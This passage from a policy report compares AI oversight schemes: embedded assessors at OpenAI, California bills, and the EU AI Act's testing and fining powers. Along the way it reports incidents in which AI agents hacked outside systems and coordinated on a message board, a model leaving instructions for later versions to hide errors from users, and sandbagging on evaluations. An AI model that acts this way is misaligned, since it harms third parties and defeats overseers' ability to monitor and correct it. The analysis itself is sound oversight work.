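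Nobody, including a federal agency, yet knows how to write an adequate standard for some of these dangers. The regulator might set a minimum that every developer can already meet, and the standards would then add little at first. ARI responds that a developer can get the minimum raised for everyone by proving to the regulator that a stronger safeguard works. This could help with known problems, such as monitors that fail to stop a run, but only after someone has discovered the safeguard.

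Who chooses the private verifier matters too, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. ARI thinks no healthy market for AI verifiers exists yet, so the government would begin by doing all the examinations. In the second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each kind of danger. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A lenient verifier's report might then be compared with a stricter one, though verifiers would still have some incentive to be lenient so that developers choose them.

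Two other parts of the plan address problems from 2026. First, developers would report every quarter on how much of their research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee it, and would report important changes within four business days. These reports would give a regulator early warning if fewer human decisions remained to examine. Second, senior officials could order a temporary halt to dangerous training, internal use or release. An order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This power would not have helped during the Hugging Face attack unless somebody had alerted the government, because OpenAI itself did not know that its agents were responsible.

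In 2025, California's legislature also considered two bills on private certifiers and auditors, but neither became law that year. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required people who audit AI systems to register with the state.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

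### Four assessors for OpenAI

While legislators debated audits, some developers agreed to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with working access to a developer's staff, systems and documents. Earlier evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have revealed the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

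GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends that developers start with three areas: monitoring of the agents they use internally, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended). It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations. The assignments in the table come from OpenAI's announcement (as quoted by thezvi), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

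| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behavior that existing tests missed | One run at first, with a broader review of monitoring still under negotiation |
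| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training to find faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment is the most detailed. Its team will check whether training rewarded models for subverting controls, whether hard tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. There is some reason for these checks, since UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an earlier finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. To look for the rewards that encouraged this, an assessor needs access to training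 records as well as the finished model.

All four assignments concern models or the company's tests and monitors. None is mainly about security controls and permissions, the second area on GovAI's list, which would have included OpenAI's shared package server. thezvi also criticizes the assignments because none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. California already requires OpenAI to follow its own framework but does not require an outside audit of whether it does, and the new assessors will not provide one.

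### What the assessors may see and say

Apollo's researchers may interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can suggest others. If someone else approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

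This restriction could matter a great deal. An assessor who could read the on-call staff's messages in June might have asked why they let the hacking test continue after an alert, while one who could speak only to approved employees would have needed to know whom to ask for.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company also has a security reason for some limits, since an assessor who can copy training methods is the kind of insider threat that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. That risk justifies close control over code and model weights, but it is a weaker reason to stop an employee from describing a safety problem to someone who has already signed a confidentiality agreement.

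Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the data looks bad. Outsiders will have trouble telling which reason led OpenAI to withhold something, since a document about a failed safeguard could be both embarrassing and a security risk.

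Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its work with OpenAI. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier runs. They may ask for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce keeps editorial control over its report, but OpenAI reads it first and may ask Transluce to redact confidential information.

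Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about its results for internal-only models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce discovered something similar in December, it could tell OpenAI's board but not the public, at least under this agreement. The restriction protects plans for unreleased products, but it also hides results for the models outsiders know least about. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

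### Who chooses them, who pays them, and what they can stop

OpenAI chose the four organizations. It must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal when an evaluator might also work for a competitor, but it lets the company being assessed decide which conflicts matter, and OpenAI has little reason to object to an assessor who hopes for more work from it.

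Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, so it lacks the direct incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, although OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and office space. Transluce also hopes to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide on that after seeing the first report. Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi thinks its assignment looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much is fair evidence that money does not control Goodfire, but its main readers will still be the people whose work it examines.

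Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral either, but some former insiders agree. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He now calls the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He recalled asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given Altman's public promise.

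Transluce first raises disputes over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may also contact the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release. But the board committee can delay a release, so an unwelcome finding will at least reach people with the authority to act on it. The committee may still do nothing, and a report that takes six weeks will probably come too late for a run like the one in September, which needed a decision within minutes.

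Anthropic had committed first. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for its competitors. thezvi describes the pledge as one for independent evaluators with employee-level access, and says Altman promised the same day to match it. As written, Anthropic's pledge is more generous than the terms OpenAI agreed to in November, but Altman's promise sounded just as generous before anyone negotiated over Slack, interviews and redactions. Anthropic had already dropped one safety pledge in February, and neither California nor New York could force either company to keep its assessors.

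## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI: duties on the provider and power to test the model

OpenAI decided which of its models the embedded assessors could see and which employees they could interview. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, and test it. The Act's rules for these models also place duties on the provider, the company that offers a model in the EU. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

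### Two sets of duties

Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build products on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help copyright holders, among others, exercise their rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

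A provider could fulfill all these duties with a model that deceives its users, as long as the paperwork was in order.

Article 51 covers a smaller group, models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely, for example by harming public health or security. It presumes that a model belongs to the group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that computing thresholds go out of date, since the Commission could add a small but capable model such as o1-mini, though someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

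Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Both sets of duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. EU legislators have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

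### One model's path through the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how thoroughly a provider should test a model or how quickly it should report an incident. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in these details. According to the European Commission, two of its chapters help providers comply with Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, is for the few companies covered by Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out that third chapter. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

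Suppose a company that has signed starts training Heron, a model it plans to sell in the EU and that will exceed the 10^25 threshold.

| Stage | What the company does | Conduct or behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Sets risk levels, chooses the safeguards for each, and assigns responsibility | Governs conduct |
| Training | Runs quick tests at points it chose beforehand | Examines behavior |
| Risk analysis | Works out how Heron could do large-scale harm, and how likely that is | Governs conduct |
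| Full evaluation | Has its own staff test Heron thoroughly | Examines behavior |
| External evaluation | Has independent evaluators test Heron | Examines behavior |
| Decision | Goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable | Governs conduct |
| Model report | Sends its reasons and test results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules | Governs conduct |
| After release | Monitors Heron and gives outside researchers access | Examines behavior |
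| Serious incident | Investigates and reports within days | Governs conduct |

Even the stages that examine behavior only require testing. The Code doesn't set a score that Heron must stay below, so none of the stages is a performance standard like the *Salmonella* limits.

**Framework.** The company must tell the Commission that it is developing a model of this class. It must finish its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. For hacking, the framework might define one level at which Heron helps a skilled attacker and a higher one at which it finds and exploits unknown flaws on its own. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level Heron has not yet reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level any of them has reached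 so far.

The Code also recommends that a board committee oversee the risks and that the executives who run research and products manage them. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how well they do it. This arrangement provides more independence than the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had, but everyone involved still works for the company.

**Risk analysis.** The company must always consider four dangers:

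- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider also has to look for other risks, and for tendencies in the model that could make them worse. The Code's list of tendencies includes "colluding" with other AI models. Samwald and colleagues published that list a year before OpenAI's agents organized themselves on a message board. A reviewer using the list in early 2026 would have had some reason to ask what many agents might do together, even if nobody expected an attack on that scale.

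**Evaluation.** The company's testers get the version of Heron with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning where appropriate. They must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behavior. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, much longer than METR's six days at OpenAI.

Independent evaluators then do their own tests. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control, but the company selects them. Unlike the reform in Gujarat, the Code doesn't provide for assigning evaluators at random. The company can skip this stage if Heron is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, fails to find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.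 Companies might use this second exception often, because qualified evaluators are scarce.

**Decision.** The company may continue to develop, sell or use Heron only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, under criteria that it wrote itself. This resembles the weakness that ARI sees in the state laws, which hold a developer to its own plan, however modest. The Code goes somewhat further because the company has to justify its criteria and keep its framework at least state-of-the-art, though the state of the art is a low standard if every developer's methods are poor.

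In the model report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. An offshore safety case has a similar purpose, but HSE had to accept the case before anyone could operate the installation. The AI Office doesn't have to approve Heron, but the company must send it the report by the day of release. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report from it.

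For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what Heron did, so that the AI Office can see some of the evidence and not just the scores. But if Heron cheated in 1% of its test runs, five random examples would miss the cheating about 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 300 examples would reduce the chance of missing it to about 5%.

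After release, the company has to give independent researchers free access to Heron, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual circumstances. These terms are much better than the ones Transluce accepted for its work at OpenAI, but they apply to models on the market, while the ban on Transluce publishing results concerned models used only inside OpenAI.

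If an agent running on Heron breaks into a French hospital's computers, the company has five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline would be two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

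OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after its security team recorded the Medicare break-in. A five-day limit would have shortened that delay but would not have affected the eight weeks before it, because the five days begin only when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, set out the Commission's main powers over providers.

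Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it received was insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, an advisory group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access to the model through an API, the interface that customers' programs use, or through other technical means, including the source code.

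Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Any request must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation under Article 92 has produced "serious and substantiated concern". An official who suspects from the paperwork that Heron is dangerous therefore can't ask for better safeguards under this clause until someone has tested Heron. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model doesn't require an evaluation first.

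The Commission can also make commitments offered by a provider binding. This power would be useful with companies that have rewritten their safety promises. If Anthropic had offered the Commission its old pledge on pausing development, and the Commission had made it binding, Anthropic could not have dropped the pledge just by revising its policy.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* on ai-act-law.eu. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The 3% figure sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, whereas California can demand at most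 $1 million per violation.

That makes concealment risky even if the AI Office checks very few models. With a maximum fine of €600 million, a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined the full amount would cost the company €60 million on average, probably more than an honest evaluation would cost. The calculation depends on whether regulators can detect the lie and are willing to impose a large fine.

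### The first requests

The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and plans to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't sufficient.

Published accounts disagree about when the AI Office first requested information from providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives August 29, but that can't be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

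The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later gave a breakdown in an interview covered by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent the companies asked about safety guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, so it was using the requests partly to tell them what it expected.

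Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests for information. Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model must supply what the Commission asks for. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also describes the requests as binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, providers of certain AI systems can decline a simple request.

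The Commission knew about the first agent incidents before August. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported them to the Commission before they became public. But the Commission still lacked a full account. In early November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

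ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported the reason Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had been sending incident reports but sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. If she is right, a company can answer every question truthfully and still omit an incident it hasn't discovered.

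These questions are probably not an investigation, although some news reports call them one. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said the Commission could also open investigations. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach of the Act.

### Thirty-six people

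The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all of them worked full time on the ten or so companies with the most advanced models, there would be fewer than four people per company. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had more than 20 engineers for that one manufacturer and still missed the danger of MCAS.

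Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher number. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The two numbers may reflect different ways of counting staff, but the difference hardly matters. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

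The AI Office has help from the Scientific Panel and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as lead scientific adviser, whose tasks include model testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter more than a few extra inspectors. OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July attack, and a similar warning to the AI Office would give it a reason to ask for the monitoring records.

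### Does the Act apply to a test?

The agents that prompted the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were being tested when they broke into other organizations' systems. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market, and it excludes models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Recital 97 of the preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), also excludes models used before their release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities".

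Some legal experts therefore think the Act did not apply to these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico says this broad interpretation could lead to the first court cases.

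The official's position is sensible, because an agent that breaks into someone's server does the same harm whether it is a product or a prototype. Hardwareluxx also points out that the Act's general exclusion for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent on the open internet is in the real world even if nobody meant it to be there. A provider could reply that its purpose was still research, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory model into a product.

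The official's interpretation would also work badly as a safeguard. The duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks are useful only before it does damage, so they would come too late if the Act started to apply when the model escaped. The company might still have to report the incident and cooperate afterwards, which would help but wouldn't prevent the first break-in.

An exemption may also be easier to justify for one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack than for the other. OpenAI sells one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. Samwald and colleagues define a model broadly enough to include versions with few or no safeguards, so running Sol without its filters doesn't make it a different model under the Code. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI already had duties for it. The argument for an exemption is much stronger for the unreleased research model, even though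 that model carried out most of the attack.

Even if a court sided with the Commission, the remedies in Article 93 would not work well for such a model. A company can't withdraw or recall something it has never sold. The Commission might order measures to reduce the risk after an evaluation, but the article contains no explicit power to stop a training run. By contrast, ARI's proposal for an American regulator would let officials halt one for 72 hours.

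### What a model evaluation can miss

Tests can reveal a model's faults, but a good result doesn't prove that it has none. Poor instructions or too little computing time can make a capable model look harmless, and a laboratory task may differ from real use in important ways. Testing one agent at a time reveals little about how a thousand would work together. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Samwald and colleagues list this ability as a possible source of systemic risk, and their definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. They require evaluators to use the best available methods against sandbagging, which can include training the model further on the task to bring out hidden abilities. This works better for abilities than for tendencies. If Heron becomes good at hacking after a little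 extra training, evaluators learn that it can hack, but not how often the original Heron would do so when it detected no monitoring. Virkkunen acknowledged in the TVN24 interview that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time.

### What the Commission could find out for itself

Even so, the power to test is an advance on the other laws. New York City's law lets officials check for a hiring audit but gives them no power to rerun it, and California relies on what a developer publishes or reports. The AI Office can repeat a provider's evaluation and compare the results. If Heron's maker reported that the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks and the AI Office got 40%, the company would have to explain the difference. The researchers in Gujarat exposed false pollution reports in much the same way, by repeating the measurements. When a model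 has been released and existing tests can measure its danger, the EU's second set of rules therefore lets a regulator check the provider's results, which duties to plan and document do not.

This advantage is much smaller for what went wrong in 2026. To find OpenAI's shared package server or the agents' message boards, an inspector would have needed the company's logs and someone to explain how its test systems were connected. The Act provides for site visits and interviews, but Mondaq describes these as powers over certain AI systems, such as a product built by the same company as the underlying model. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent powers over the model itself.

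The Commission can ask for logs under Article 91 if it knows what to ask for and the provider has kept them. Samwald and colleagues warn that information leading up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost before anyone realizes it matters, so they ask companies to have procedures for recording it beforehand. The Commission's ability to investigate a model's behavior depends on duties like this one, which govern the provider's conduct.

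Records are also of little use until someone reads them. If the Commission had been able to ask OpenAI on July 1 to list every outside system its agents had broken into, an honest answer would have left out the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had not yet discovered that break-in.
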